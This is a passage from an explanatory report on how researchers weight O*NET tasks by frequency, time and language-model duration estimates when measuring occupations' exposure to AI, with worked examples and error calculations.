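| More than monthly | 10% | 8% | 24 | 1.92 |
| More than weekly | 20% | 16% | 104 | 16.64 |
| Daily | 30% | 24% | 260 | 62.40 |
| Several times daily | 15% | 12% | 780 | 93.60 |
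| Hourly or more | 10% | 8% | 2,080 | 166.40 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | 341.32 |

Workers do the task about 341 times a year on average. The 8% who do it hourly account for about 49% of the total, while the 36% who do it, but less than daily, account for under 6%. The average is far above the median, which is 104 times a year.

A yearly count therefore depends heavily on a few respondents. In a sample of 60, 8% is about five people. If one of them had answered "daily" instead of "hourly or more", the count would fall by 30, or 9%.

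ONS instead converted the same answers by giving each frequency category a time weight, its estimate of the fraction of a worker's total time that goes to a task done that often. The weights run only from 0.02 to 0.16. Multiplying each weight by the percentage of all workers in that category and adding the results gives the task a score of 7.32. The 8% of workers who do the task hourly contribute 1.28 of that, or about 17%.

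| How often | All workers | ONS time weight | Share of the ONS score | Share of the yearly count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly or less | 4% | 0.02 | 1.1% | 0.01% |
| More than yearly | 8% | 0.03 | 3.3% | 0.1% |
| More than monthly | 8% | 0.06 | 6.6% | 0.6% |
| More than weekly | 16% | 0.08 | 17.5% | 4.9% |
| Daily | 24% | 0.10 | 32.8% | 18.3% |
| Several times daily | 12% | 0.13 | 21.3% | 27.4% |
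| Hourly or more | 8% | 0.16 | 17.5% | 48.8% |

ONS then divides each task's score by the occupation's total, as Bouquet and Sheffi do with their counts. In its example, the occupation's three tasks have scores of 7.32, 8.13 and 1.05, so the first gets a 44% share of the time.

The weights are so flat because ONS expects frequent tasks to be short and rare ones to be long. A worker might spend five minutes of every hour on an hourly task, or 8.3% of the day, while an annual report may take several days. In a working year of 2,080 hours, a weight of 0.02 is about 42 hours, roughly a week's work for a task done once a year. A weight of 0.16 is just under ten minutes of every hour.

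To choose the factors, ONS reviewed the tasks that respondents most often put in each category and ran regressions across occupations and tasks. It still calls the factors "fairly arbitrary" and asks for further research. Bouquet and Sheffi cite the ONS work as a precedent for treating every occurrence of a task as equally long, but ONS flattened its weights because it didn't believe that occurrences were equally long.

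The choice of conversion can reverse which of two tasks counts for more. Suppose a job consists of the example task and one other, which every worker does more than weekly. By yearly count, the example task gets 341 and the other gets 104, so the example task makes up 77% of the job. By ONS's weights, they get 7.32 and 8.00, so it makes up 48%. If AI could help only with the example task, the job's exposure would be 77% with the first conversion and 48% with the second, from the same survey answers and AI scores.

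### Adjusting for hours worked, and other routes

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues convert frequency answers to occurrences per working day, with 7 for "hourly or more", 2 for "several times daily" and 1 for "daily". They also add back the workers who never do the task. For answers less frequent than daily, they adjust the value for each occupation using weekly hours and weeks worked per year from the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey of employment. Where the survey has no figures, they assume 40 hours a week for 52 weeks a year.

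The adjustment matters for seasonal and part-time work. Someone who works 26 weeks a year has 130 working days, so a yearly task comes up once in 130 days instead of once in 260 and should count twice as much relative to a daily task. Bouquet and Sheffi's fixed numbers give the yearly task the same weight in both cases.

For most tasks, though, the two conversions give similar results. In the ONS example, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' conversion gives 0.08 × 7 + 0.12 × 2 + 0.24 × 1 = 1.04 occurrences a day from the three most frequent categories. The rarer categories add less than a tenth of an occurrence a day, so the workers who do the task hourly account for about half the total. Over a full-time year of 260 days, the total is between 280 and 290 occurrences, compared with 341 under Bouquet and Sheffi's conversion. Most of the difference arises because Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues count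 "several times" as two and Bouquet and Sheffi count it as three.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues took O*NET's frequencies as correct, apart from a spot check of a few occupations. Dental hygienists clean deposits from teeth 6.01 times a day and run community health clinics 0.001 times a day. Airline pilots monitor their instruments 5.26 times a day and evaluate other pilots 0.43 times. The order is sensible in each case, but the sizes are less convincing. At 0.43 times a day, the average pilot evaluates a colleague about twice a week, which seems far too often for most pilots. If only 6% of pilots answered "hourly or more", the average would be that high even if the rest never did an evaluation.

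Brandes and Wattenhofer (2016), in *Opening the Frey/Osborne Black Box*, use a computer to choose the values instead. To split up Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's well-known estimates of how likely each occupation is to be automated, they needed each task's share of the job. Their program finds seven values for every job, one for each frequency category. A more frequent category can't have a lower value than a rarer one, and the shares of the job's tasks must add up to 1, within 1%. Among the values that meet these rules, the program picks those that differ least between related jobs.

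For judges, the shares run from 2.7% for performing weddings to 10.1% for reading pleadings and motions, a much narrower spread than yearly counts can produce. But neither rule ties the category values to how many times a year workers do a task. Giving all seven categories the same value would satisfy both rules and give every task the same share. Brandes and Wattenhofer also don't correct for relevance, so judges who never perform weddings don't affect the share for weddings.

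A researcher who only needs to separate frequent tasks from rare ones doesn't have to choose values. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), a theory of automation that treats a job as a sequence of tasks, keeps a task if enough respondents put it in a frequent category, with cutoffs of 20%, 35%, 50% and 65%. If only "hourly or more" counted as frequent, the task in the ONS example would fail every cutoff, because only 10% of the workers who do it chose that answer. If "daily" counted too, 55% would qualify, and the task would pass every cutoff except the highest. This approach still requires choosing which categories count as frequent and where to set the cutoff, and it can't show how much more one task counts than another.

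### Carrying the sampling error through

O*NET's percentages come from samples that often have only a few dozen respondents, so every frequency share has a margin of error. Bouquet and Sheffi calculate this margin in stages that follow the steps of the main calculation.

They begin with the share of all workers in each category, which is relevance times a frequency percentage. Both have standard errors, and the variance (the square of the standard error) of their product is

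Var(R × F) = F² × Var(R) + R² × Var(F) + Var(R) × Var(F)

This holds if the errors in the two figures are unrelated, but O*NET doesn't publish the data needed to check that. If 60 workers drawn at random had given the answers in the ONS example, relevance would have a standard error of 5.2 percentage points, and the 10% who answered "hourly or more" would have one of 4.3 points. The formula then gives a standard error of 3.5 points for the 8% of all workers who gave that answer.

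The next stage is the yearly count, which is harder because the errors in the eight categories are linked. The percentages must add up to 100, so a sample with too many workers in one category must have too few in others. O*NET publishes the standard error of each percentage but not the covariances, which measure how the errors move together. Many sets of covariances would fit the published standard errors and the fixed total. Bouquet and Sheffi use a computer to find the set with the smallest sum of squares, to avoid assuming stronger links than the data require.

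In the example of 60 randomly drawn workers, the covariances can be calculated exactly. The yearly count of 341 has a standard error of 73 and a 95% interval of about 200 to 480. Treating the eight errors as unrelated would give a standard error of 81. Real O*NET samples are usually less precise than random samples of the same size, as the shuttle drivers' figures showed earlier.

The last stage is the share itself. If s is a task's share, m its yearly count and M the occupation's total, then

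Var(s) ≈ [(1 − 2s) × Var(m) + s² × Var(M)] / M²

The formula has two terms because a task's count is part of the total it is divided by. For farm labor contractors' supervision of employees, s is 0.24, and the standard errors of m and M are 116 and 272, respectively. The formula gives s a standard error of 5.4 percentage points, as in the table.

This formula assumes that errors in different tasks are unrelated, but the same people rated all the tasks. If some respondents tend to choose high frequencies for everything, their answers raise all the counts together, and the shares are less uncertain than the formula implies. If contractors who pay wages more often tend to supervise less often, the shares are more uncertain than it implies. Bouquet and Sheffi list this dependence between tasks as something to improve.

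Any error in a task's share carries over to the exposure score. Suppose AI could help farm labor contractors only with paying wages. Their exposure would equal that task's share, 17.5%, with a 95% interval from 3% to 32%. Equal weights would give one task in seven, or 14%, so the survey data are too imprecise to show that frequency shares and equal weights give different results for this occupation. The interval also leaves out any error in the yearly counts, from 1 to 2,080, assigned to the frequency answers. The comparison with ONS suggests that these counts may add more uncertainty than sampling does.

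Bouquet and Sheffi had to use a smaller sample to get these standard errors. Version 29.0 of O*NET had ratings for 17,639 tasks in 879 occupations. They dropped tasks with no answers from workers and tasks whose estimates were too imprecise or impossible to calculate, which left 12,495 tasks in 663 occupations. They then calculated the smallest and largest variance each yearly count could have, given O*NET's published errors, and removed 670 tasks whose estimate lay almost at one end of that range. They also removed 52 tasks because a 5% change in the published variances changed the result disproportionately, and a few in occupations with fewer than three usable tasks. After allowing for overlaps, 11,775 tasks in 661 occupations remained.

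Dropping a task sets its share to zero and raises all the other shares. If the dropped tasks actually make up 20% of an occupation, each remaining share is 25% too high. That may be acceptable for someone who needs standard errors, but someone who only wants an exposure score would do better to keep these tasks, since the yearly count uses only the percentages. Bouquet and Sheffi have released counts and shares for every version of O*NET from 20.1 onward, but not yet the variances.

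A task's share stays the same from one O*NET release to the next and then jumps, because O*NET surveys most occupations again only after many years. ONS wanted a yearly series for the UK, so it drew a straight line between successive surveys of each occupation. Most occupations had two or three surveys between 2003 and 2021. The straight lines smooth the series but add no information about when the work changed.

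### How much the conversion matters

To check whether their results depend on their numbers, Bouquet and Sheffi recalculated the shares with two other sets: an "aggressive" set, which assumes that people work 365 days a year, and a "compressed" set, which narrows the gap between rare and frequent tasks. The table adds the ONS weights, divided by 0.02 so that a yearly task again counts as 1.

| How often | Baseline | Aggressive | Compressed | ONS, rescaled |
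|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly or less | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| More than yearly | 4 | 6 | 2 | 1.5 |
| More than monthly | 24 | 52 | 5 | 3 |
| More than weekly | 104 | 156 | 10 | 4 |
| Daily | 260 | 365 | 25 | 5 |
| Several times daily | 780 | 1,095 | 50 | 6.5 |
| Hourly or more | 2,080 | 2,920 | 100 | 8 |

Bouquet and Sheffi compared the shares of 9,821 tasks under different sets of numbers using R², which is 1 when the shares under one set are an exact straight-line function of the shares under the other. R² was 0.966 between the baseline and compressed sets, and 0.670 between the baseline and aggressive sets. The rankings of tasks agreed closely in both comparisons, with correlations of 0.987 and 0.907. They concluded that the order of tasks within a job is stable whatever the exact numbers.

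The test is less demanding than it looks, because even the compressed set counts an hourly task 100 times as much as a yearly one, while ONS counts it only 8 times as much. In the two-task job described above, the example task's share is 77% with the baseline numbers, 69% with the compressed ones and 48% with ONS's. Most of the disagreement therefore lies outside the range that Bouquet and Sheffi tested.

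Pooling all the occupations also raises R². Whatever the conversion, the average task share is 12.5% in an occupation with 8 tasks and 2.5% in one with 40, so part of the agreement between two sets of shares comes from differences in the number of tasks. A better test for exposure research would compare the shares within each occupation, or compare the exposure scores themselves.

The result for the aggressive set is hard to explain. Its numbers for the three most frequent categories are 1.4 times the baseline, and multiplying every count by the same factor leaves the shares unchanged. Only the rarer categories rise by a different factor, and they usually make up little of the total. In the ONS example the yearly count rises from 341 to 482, almost exactly 1.4 times, and in the two-task job the share moves only from 77% to 76%. The aggressive shares should therefore be much closer to the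 baseline than the compressed ones are, yet their published R² is much lower. Bouquet and Sheffi attribute the difference to the monthly and weekly numbers, but those numbers seem too small to cause it. The calculation may have used values other than the printed ones. Until someone reruns it, the 0.670 is weak evidence for or against the method.

### A few tasks make up much of the job

Frequency shares are much more uneven than weights based on importance or core status. Bouquet and Sheffi combined O*NET's detailed occupations into 290 census occupations and ranked the tasks in each by their share. On average, the largest task accounts for 12% of an occupation, the top three for 31% and the top five for 46%. The median occupation has 19 tasks, so three tasks would account for about 16% if all shares were equal. When occupations are weighted by full-time-equivalent employment, the top three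 tasks account for 29%.

Concentration varies widely across occupations. In a slightly larger set of 329 occupations, the top three tasks make up 36% of an occupation on average, and the largest single task ranges from under 1% to 68%. Combining occupations lowers task shares. If a census occupation joins two detailed ones of equal size with entirely different tasks, every task's share is halved, so the detailed occupations are probably more concentrated than the 31% figure indicates.

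Sampling error, by contrast, makes the top three tasks' combined share look larger. These are the tasks with the highest estimated shares, and some rank there because the sample overstated them. If an occupation had 19 tasks with equal true shares, each estimated with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, the three highest estimates would add up to about 22%, not the true 16%. Errors of that relative size are normal in the farm labor contractors' table, so chance could account for a noticeable part of the measured concentration.

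The conversion probably has a larger effect. An occupation might have 19 tasks that everyone does: three several times a day, six daily and ten more than once a week. The three most frequent tasks then make up 47% of the job with the baseline numbers, 38% with the compressed numbers and 22% with the ONS weights. The survey answers show that workers do some tasks far more often than others, but whether those tasks fill a third of the working day depends on how long each one takes.

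## Why frequency is not time

Multiplying each yearly count by the task's duration turns frequency shares into time shares. For task i in an occupation with n tasks,

time shareᵢ = mᵢdᵢ / (m₁d₁ + m₂d₂ + … + mₙdₙ)

where m is the yearly count and d is the duration, the hours that one occurrence takes. Since O*NET doesn't record d, Bouquet and Sheffi set every d to 1, which turns the formula into the frequency share. The common value makes no difference. If every occurrence took three hours, the 3 would appear in every term and cancel out. But an occupation's frequency shares all equal its time shares only if every task takes equally long.

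When durations differ, the error in each share is easy to calculate:

time shareᵢ = frequency shareᵢ × dᵢ / D

D is the average length of an occurrence across everything the worker does in a year. If tasks are weighted by frequency, a task half as long as D gets twice its true share of the worker's time, and a task ten times as long as D gets a tenth of its true share.

Treating frequency as time makes the strong assumption that every occurrence of every task takes equally long. Farm labor contractors' task counts add up to about 1,960 occurrences a year, so in a full-time year of 2,080 hours each occurrence would last 64 minutes, whether the contractor was handing out tools, paying wages or driving a crew to a distant field.

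### A job with three tasks

Suppose a worker spends 2,080 hours a year on three tasks. The worker answers queries for 15 minutes of every hour, does one five-hour analysis a day, and writes an annual report that takes 260 hours.

| Task | Times a year | Hours each time | Hours a year | Frequency share | Time share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer queries | 2,080 | 0.25 | 520 | 88.9% | 25.0% |
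| Do the daily analysis | 260 | 5 | 1,300 | 11.1% | 62.5% |
| Write the annual report | 1 | 260 | 260 | 0.04% | 12.5% |

If AI speeds up only the queries, the job's exposure is 89% by frequency and 25% by time. If AI speeds up only the analysis, exposure is 11% by frequency and 62.5% by time. Exposure by frequency is therefore eight times as high in the first case as in the second, although the analysis takes two and a half times as many hours as the queries. The report takes six and a half working weeks, but whether AI can write it has almost no effect on the frequency-based figure.

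The size of the error in exposure follows from a formula like the one for importance weights:

time-based exposure − frequency-based exposure = r × SD(s) × SD(d) / mean(d)

Here s is the exposure score and r is the correlation between s and d. Each occurrence counts once, so the queries enter 2,080 times and the report once. When AI speeds up only the queries, this gives −0.324 × 0.315 × 5.56 / 0.889 = −0.64, which is the drop from 89% to 25%. The standard deviation of duration is more than six times its mean, so even a weak correlation with exposure changes the result a lot. In the earlier example with importance weights, the ratings' standard deviation was only a tenth of their mean.

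Unequal task durations don't distort the exposure figure if r is zero, meaning AI helps with long and short tasks alike. Bouquet and Sheffi's results give some reason to doubt that it does. They had a language model sort O*NET tasks into routine and non-routine. Weighted by frequency share and employment, 67% of the work that the 2023 labels put in E1, where a chatbot alone can halve the time, was routine mental work. In E2, where halving the time also takes added software, 70% was non-routine mental work. If non-routine tasks take longer, as Bouquet and Sheffi think likely, frequency shares tend to overstate how much work a chatbot can speed up by itself and understate how much it could speed up with added software.

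### The case for using frequency anyway

Bouquet and Sheffi acknowledge that tasks differ in duration but argue that this matters little. Their yearly task counts range from 1 to 2,080, more than three orders of magnitude, while they think it unlikely that one task takes more than ten times as long as another. If counts and durations were unrelated and each spread evenly over its range on a logarithmic scale, counts would explain about nine-tenths of the variation in the logarithm of time spent. Ignoring duration would therefore lose little and would avoid inventing thousands of durations that no survey has measured.

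Bouquet and Sheffi also tested the assumption by multiplying the duration of every non-routine task by the same factor, leaving routine tasks at 1, and recalculating the shares. The R² between the new and original shares was 0.86 when non-routine tasks took twice as long, stayed above 0.71 for factors up to three, and was 0.56 when they took five times as long. They concluded that frequency is the dominant signal, but acknowledged that their method may give too little weight to rare, lengthy "deep work".

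The argument about ranges is weaker than it looks, because 1 to 2,080 is the range of the codes for the survey's answers. Workers in the same occupation give different answers, so the tasks' average counts span a narrower range. The farm labor contractors' counts run only from 116 to 471, a factor of four, so tenfold differences in duration would matter more than differences in the counts. Other occupations do have a wide range. Dental hygienists, for example, clean teeth thousands of times as often as they run community clinics. But tasks that workers do at least daily make up most of a frequency-weighted score, and the codes for those run only from 260 to 2,080, a factor of eight.

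The tenfold limit on durations is also hard to accept. ONS gives the example of a five-minute task done every hour and an annual report. If the report takes three eight-hour days, it takes 288 times as long as the five-minute task.

### What the duration test misses

The multiplier in the test depends only on whether a task is routine. The test follows Autor and colleagues in calling a task routine if it follows explicit rules, however long it takes. The instructions to the model that sorted the tasks list data entry, which can fill a shift, as routine and deciphering the handwriting on a check, which takes seconds, as non-routine.

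Even correct labels would not show whether rarer tasks in the same class take longer. If every task in an occupation has the same label, the multiplier cancels out and the shares do not change, however much the real durations differ. In the three-task job, suppose the queries are routine and the other two tasks are not. The table shows the shares for several multipliers.

| Task | No multiplier | Twice as long | 5 times | 20 times | True time share |
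|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer queries | 88.9% | 79.9% | 61.4% | 28.5% | 25.0% |
| Do the daily analysis | 11.1% | 20.0% | 38.4% | 71.2% | 62.5% |
| Write the annual report | 0.04% | 0.08% | 0.15% | 0.27% | 12.5% |

A multiplier of 20 is right for an analysis, which takes 20 times as long as a query. But the report still gets only about a forty-fifth of its true share, because the test treats it as no longer than an analysis. With milder multipliers, one job's exposure can change a lot even when R² across all tasks is high. A factor of five, which gave an R² of 0.56 across all occupations, lowers this job's exposure from 89% to 61% if AI helps only with the queries.

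The test also compares two sets of shares that come from the same counts, except that some of the counts behind the second set have been multiplied by a constant. R² would probably have been about as high if Bouquet and Sheffi had replaced O*NET's answers with random numbers that had the same spread. The test therefore shows how much a particular kind of error would change the shares, but it gives no evidence that the shares are close to how workers spend their time. That would require comparing the shares with measured hours.

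Rare tasks are likely to take longer each time, because how often a task is done limits how long it can last. A year has about 2,080 working hours, so a task done n times a year can't take more than 2,080/n hours each time. An hourly task can last at most an hour and a daily task at most eight, while a yearly task could in principle take months, though rare tasks can be short too.

The ONS weights assume a pattern of this kind. The length they imply for one occurrence of a task is the yearly hours its weight represents divided by Bouquet and Sheffi's yearly number of occurrences.

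| How often | Times a year | Hours a year, from the ONS weight | Implied length of one occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly or less | 1 | 42 | 42 hours |
| More than yearly | 4 | 62 | 16 hours |
| More than monthly | 24 | 125 | 5 hours |
| More than weekly | 104 | 166 | 1 hour 36 minutes |
| Daily | 260 | 208 | 48 minutes |
| Several times daily | 780 | 270 | 21 minutes |
| Hourly or more | 2,080 | 333 | 10 minutes |

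The longest occurrence of a task in the table lasts 260 times as long as the shortest. ONS chose the weights partly by judgment, so the table isn't evidence of how long tasks really take, but most of its rows are more plausible than the assumption that every task takes the same time per occurrence.

If duration fell in exact proportion to frequency, every task would take the same number of hours a year, and equal weights would be correct. If duration didn't depend on frequency at all, frequency shares would be correct. The ONS weights are much closer to equal weights than to frequency shares, so frequency shares are not necessarily better than counting tasks, even though they use more data. In the three-task job, if AI helps only with the queries, equal weights give an exposure of 33%, much nearer to the true 25% than the frequency-based 89%. That job is an unfavorable case for frequency,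 which should do better than equal weights in jobs made up of short tasks of similar length.

Frequency seems to be a poor stand-in for the time workers spend on a task. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ranked each occupation's tasks by frequency and by their own estimates of total time. The two rankings had a statistically significant correlation in only 131 of 876 occupations. The average correlation in those 131 was −0.317, which means that about two-thirds of task pairs were in the opposite order. The method used to estimate time makes task lengths as different as possible, which favors long, rare tasks and probably exaggerates the disagreement.

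### Errors that durations would not fix

Durations for every task would remove the largest source of error but leave several others.

O*NET's top frequency category, "hourly or more", is open-ended, so counting it as once an hour can understate how often a task is done. Correcting only this count, or only adding task durations, can make the estimated share of time less accurate. Suppose a call center worker takes 60 six-minute calls a day and spends the other two hours on one daily review. Calls take 75% of the day. Counted as once an hour, they come to 2,080 a year instead of 15,600, and make up 89% of task repetitions. With the correct count, their share would be 98%, further from the truth, because the undercount partly offsets the error from ignoring duration. With the correct durations but the capped count, calls would get 208 hours a year and the review 520, so the share for calls would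 fall to 29%.

Workers also do tasks at the same time, but a time share assumes that each hour belongs to one task. If a pilot watches the instruments throughout a five-hour flight and talks to controllers for one of those hours, the tasks add up to six hours. Dividing by six gives monitoring a share of 83%, splitting the shared hour equally gives it 90%, and neither answer is wrong. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues assume that nobody does two tasks at once, and Bouquet and Sheffi's shares don't allow for simultaneous tasks either. Overlapping task statements cause a similar problem. Farm labor contractors have one task of recruiting and hiring workers and another of employing foremen who deal with workers during recruiting and hiring, so a morning's recruiting could count toward both.

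Shares that add up to 100% across the listed tasks also leave out any work that O*NET doesn't list. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues allow for this work by assigning only seven hours of an eight-hour day to O*NET's tasks, leaving an hour for breaks and unlisted tasks. If half of the listed work is exposed and the remaining hour is all work, the exposure of the whole day could range from 44% to 56%, depending on how much of that hour's work AI can help with.

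Another error arises from averaging across workers. Suppose two claims adjusters each spend four hours a day on claims. One closes eight claims at half an hour each, and the other closes four at an hour each. Multiplying the average count of six by the average duration of 45 minutes gives four and a half hours, although both adjusters spend four. Faster workers do the task more often, so multiplying the two averages overstates the time. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own method but can't tell how large it is, because no data on the scale of O*NET link individual workers' speed to their frequency. A survey could avoid the problem by averaging duration over claims instead of people. The 12 claims took eight hours, or 40 minutes each, and six times 40 minutes is the correct four hours.

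### When surveys asked about time

Industrial psychologists have asked workers about time for decades as part of job analysis, the systematic description of jobs that employers use for hiring and training. In a typical question from Penn State course material, workers rate how much time they spend on a task relative to other tasks, from 1 ("much less") to 5 ("much more"). The rating covers both frequency and duration, which avoids assuming that every task takes equally long each time. It also counts a minute spent on a rare task the same as a minute on a common one.

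Workers seem able to judge the time they spend on a task separately from its other qualities, at least in some jobs. *The Construct Validity of Task Inventory Ratings* compares three sets of task ratings: job holders' ratings on relative scales, job holders' ratings on absolute scales, and supervisors' ratings on relative scales. The three sets agreed well. Ratings of time spent were also distinct from ratings of other qualities in at least one of the jobs studied. This support is modest because the distinction may not hold in other jobs.

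*A Meta-Analysis of Job Analysis Reliability* (Dierdorff and Wilson, 2003) combined 299 reliability estimates from 46 studies, covering how closely different raters agreed about the same job and how consistently a rater answered the same questions twice. Ratings of frequency and importance were the most reliable, ahead of ratings of time spent and difficulty. Job holders were less reliable than professional analysts or technical experts, which is relevant to O*NET because job holders provide most of its task ratings.

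In *Determining Important Tasks Within Jobs* (1989), sixty workers in four jobs rated their tasks on several qualities, including relative time spent and overall importance. Their judgments of importance mainly reflected how critical a task was and how hard it was to learn. Scores built from those two qualities were more reliable than ratings of relative time and matched the average importance ratings better. This supports the view that importance is a poor substitute for time and suggests that time is harder to rate.

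These findings support asking about frequency, but they are a weak reason to use it in place of time. Reliability measures whether answers are consistent, and workers could agree perfectly that they answer queries every hour without revealing whether the queries take 10 minutes or 50. Some of the disagreement may also be real, since two people with the same job title can divide their days differently. More respondents can make up for the random part of the disagreement, but they can't recover durations from a question about frequency. Under the Spearman-Brown formula, which Dierdorff and Wilson use to compare studies of different sizes, the reliability of an average over k raters is kR/(1 + (k − 1)R), where R is the reliability of one rater. If R is only 0.2, the average of 25 raters has a reliability of 0.86.

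A relative time scale would still limit the share of time a task could have. If tasks are rated from 1 to 5 and each rating is divided by the occupation's total, one of 20 tasks can have a share of at most 5/(5 + 19), or 21%, so the scale can't describe a truck driver who drives for most of the day. Asking workers to divide 100% of a typical month among their tasks would remove that limit, but with 20 or more tasks the question would be tedious and the answers might be careless.

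Any survey also relies on workers' memory and honesty. In an experiment by Morgeson et al. (2004), job holders inflated their ratings of abilities more than their ratings of tasks, mainly by claiming abilities that the job didn't need. This supports O*NET's practice of asking about specific tasks, though it doesn't show that the task ratings are accurate. Job holders also generally gave higher frequency ratings to broad competencies than to narrower tasks and abilities, so a loosely worded task statement might get a higher frequency rating than a precise one.

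AI exposure research has made little use of this work. Putka and colleagues reviewed 19 AI studies and found very little exchange between the two fields. In their summary of the studies' methods, only one study, a January 2026 report from Anthropic's Economic Index, weights tasks by their share of working time. The others use importance or core status, combine several ratings, or don't average over tasks.

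The review's main criticism is that researchers treat a job as the sum of its tasks. Psychologists also count contextual performance, which is behavior that supports colleagues and the organization, such as volunteering to train a new employee. O*NET has no list of such behavior. Putka and colleagues expect AI to affect it less than it affects tasks, so they think existing studies may overstate how much of a job AI can automate or assist. Some of this behavior takes separate hours and would be part of the unlisted work described above. Much of it, such as being patient with a colleague during a shared task, takes no extra time and would not change a time share.

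They also argue that adding up tasks can miss how tasks depend on one another. They propose 16 new indexes for O*NET, in which several language models would rate how far AI can automate work and how far it can assist people with it. Some indexes would cover single tasks or skills, and others would cover a whole occupation at once, which avoids the need for task weights. But the models would still have to judge how the parts of the job fit together, and nobody could inspect the weights behind that judgment. HumRRO, the research organization where two of the review's three authors work, presents the proposals as a complement to existing research.

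None of the 16 indexes measures how long a task takes. If O*NET adopts the plan, it will publish the task ratings beside its existing ratings of importance and frequency, then average the task ratings into occupation scores. Researchers could then calculate a frequency-weighted exposure score entirely from official data, but they would still have to find task durations elsewhere.

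## Estimating task time without a time survey

No survey on O*NET's scale asks workers how long their tasks take, so researchers have used language models to estimate time shares. Some asked a model how many hours a week workers spend on each task. Others asked only which of two tasks takes longer, then calculated the hours from the answers. Both methods give weights for nearly all of O*NET, but neither group of researchers compared its weights with recorded hours.

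### Asking a model for the hours

Tamkin and McCrory (2025), in *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, used time shares to estimate how much AI could raise US productivity. They gave Claude an occupation's title and its full list of O*NET tasks, and asked how many hours a week a typical worker spends on each task. They asked for numbers without reasons, and said the hours didn't have to add up to 40. They then divided each task's hours by the occupation's total to get its share of time. By this method, computer programmers spend 23% of their time writing and maintaining code and 15% analyzing and rewriting programs. Anthropic's observed exposure score uses weights of the same kind.

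Tamkin and McCrory tested Claude's time estimates in two ways, but both tests concerned the length of single pieces of work. In the first, Claude estimated how long a professional would need for the work in 1,800 conversations. Its estimates agreed closely across several wordings of the question, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.93 on a logarithmic scale. In the second, Claude estimated the length of 1,000 software tasks for which open-source developers had recorded the actual time. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the recorded times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own forecasts. Claude did well given that it saw only a title and a description, while the developers knew the code.

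But neither test covered estimating how a programmer's week divides among 20 kinds of work, which is different from estimating how long a software fix takes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write that the time shares were checked only for consistency across prompts, though even this seems to overstate the checking, because the published consistency test used conversations. Tamkin and McCrory call the time allocations approximate and say that they lack real-world data to validate Claude's estimates.

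In the software test, Claude also overestimated the time short tasks take and underestimated the time long ones take. If it does the same with weekly hours, its time shares are too even, and the tasks that take up most of a worker's time get too little weight.

Mouchel and colleagues object to the method itself, saying in their May 2026 paper that weights from a language model add "another layer of opaque model judgment" to exposure labels that already come from one. Claude's weights come without reasons, so nobody can find out why writing code got 23% and not 30%. Mouchel and colleagues prefer Bouquet and Sheffi's frequency shares, which they still used for their November 2026 index.

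The May paper describes the frequency shares as reported by workers, but workers reported only how often they do each task. Researchers added the assumption that every occurrence of every task takes the same amount of time. That assumption is easy to trace but certain to be wrong in most jobs. Claude's estimates may also be wrong, in ways that are hard to trace.

### Asking which task takes longer

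Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues first tried asking a language model how long one occurrence of each task takes. When they multiplied the answers by O*NET's frequencies, workers seemed to spend more hours on their tasks than they work in total. The durations may have been too long, or the frequencies too high. For example, O*NET's answers imply a doubtful frequency for airline pilots' evaluations of other pilots. If each evaluation took two hours, evaluations would fill 12% of the average pilot's seven-hour day. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues treat the frequencies as correct, so their method removes any excess hours by shortening the estimated durations.

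They then asked the model an easier question. For every pair of tasks in an occupation, GPT-5.2 decided which takes a typical worker longer to do once. An occupation with 20 tasks has 190 pairs. They told the model to ignore how often workers do each task, leave out idle waiting, and assume the worker has no help from generative AI. It could also answer that the two tasks take about the same time or that it couldn't tell. In one of the prompt's examples, a haircut takes a barber longer than answering a phone call, but it's unclear whether taking a payment takes longer than a booking call.

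The researchers discarded ties, undecided pairs, and any answer the model gave a probability below 70%. They used the remaining answers to rank the tasks with Copeland's method, a voting rule that scores each task by how many others it beats and how many beat it. This gives a complete order even when the answers are circular, as when A takes longer than B, B longer than C, and C longer than A. The comparisons for all 876 occupations cost $250, so other researchers could easily repeat them with a newer model.

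For long projects, one occurrence means something different in the comparisons than in O*NET's survey. The prompt defines one occurrence of writing a book as the time a writer needs to make real progress in a day. Someone who writes one long report a year will tell O*NET that the task happens yearly, but the model compares only a day's work on the report. Even if the report takes six weeks, the model might rate an all-day workshop as lasting as long or longer, and the calculation could then give the whole report less time than one workshop.

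Language models can also misjudge time when a task's description is misleading. Garikaparthi (2026, *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*) asked models to predict how long they would take to complete tasks, and their forecasts were four to seven times too long. When the labels on a pair of tasks suggested the wrong order, GPT-5 chose correctly only 18% of the time. Models may judge human work better, since these results are about computing time and the error came partly from predicting human-scale minutes for work that took the models seconds. But O*NET statements vary in how demanding they sound, and a model may rate a task as long because its wording sounds demanding.

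### From a ranking to hours

A ranking does not show how much longer one task takes than another. To get hours, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use a linear program, a method for finding the numbers that make some quantity as large as possible while obeying a set of constraints. Number an occupation's tasks from the longest to the shortest. Let d be the hours that one occurrence of a task takes and f the number of times a day that the average worker does it. The program chooses the durations that

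maximize d₁ − dₙ

subject to

f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ = 7

dᵢ ≥ dᵢ₊₁ + ε for each task and the next one in the ranking

dᵢ ≥ 0 for every task.

The first constraint makes the time spent on all the tasks add up to seven hours a day, the amount the method allows for listed work. The second keeps the tasks in the model's order, with each task longer than the next by at least a small margin, ε. A task's time share is fᵢdᵢ / 7.

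Many sets of durations can meet these constraints, and the objective in the first line determines which one is used. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose the set with the widest gap between the longest and shortest tasks because they expect most occupations to contain tasks of very different lengths. An earlier method, by Brandes and Wattenhofer (2016), also used a linear program to estimate the time spent on each task, but it used only the frequency answers, without information about how long tasks take.

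The program can be solved by hand. Lengthening any task except the longest also lengthens every task ranked above it, which uses more of the seven hours for the same increase in the gap. The gap is therefore widest when every task except the longest is as short as the constraints allow. The shortest task takes no time, the next takes ε, the one above it 2ε, and so on, and the longest takes the rest of the seven hours.

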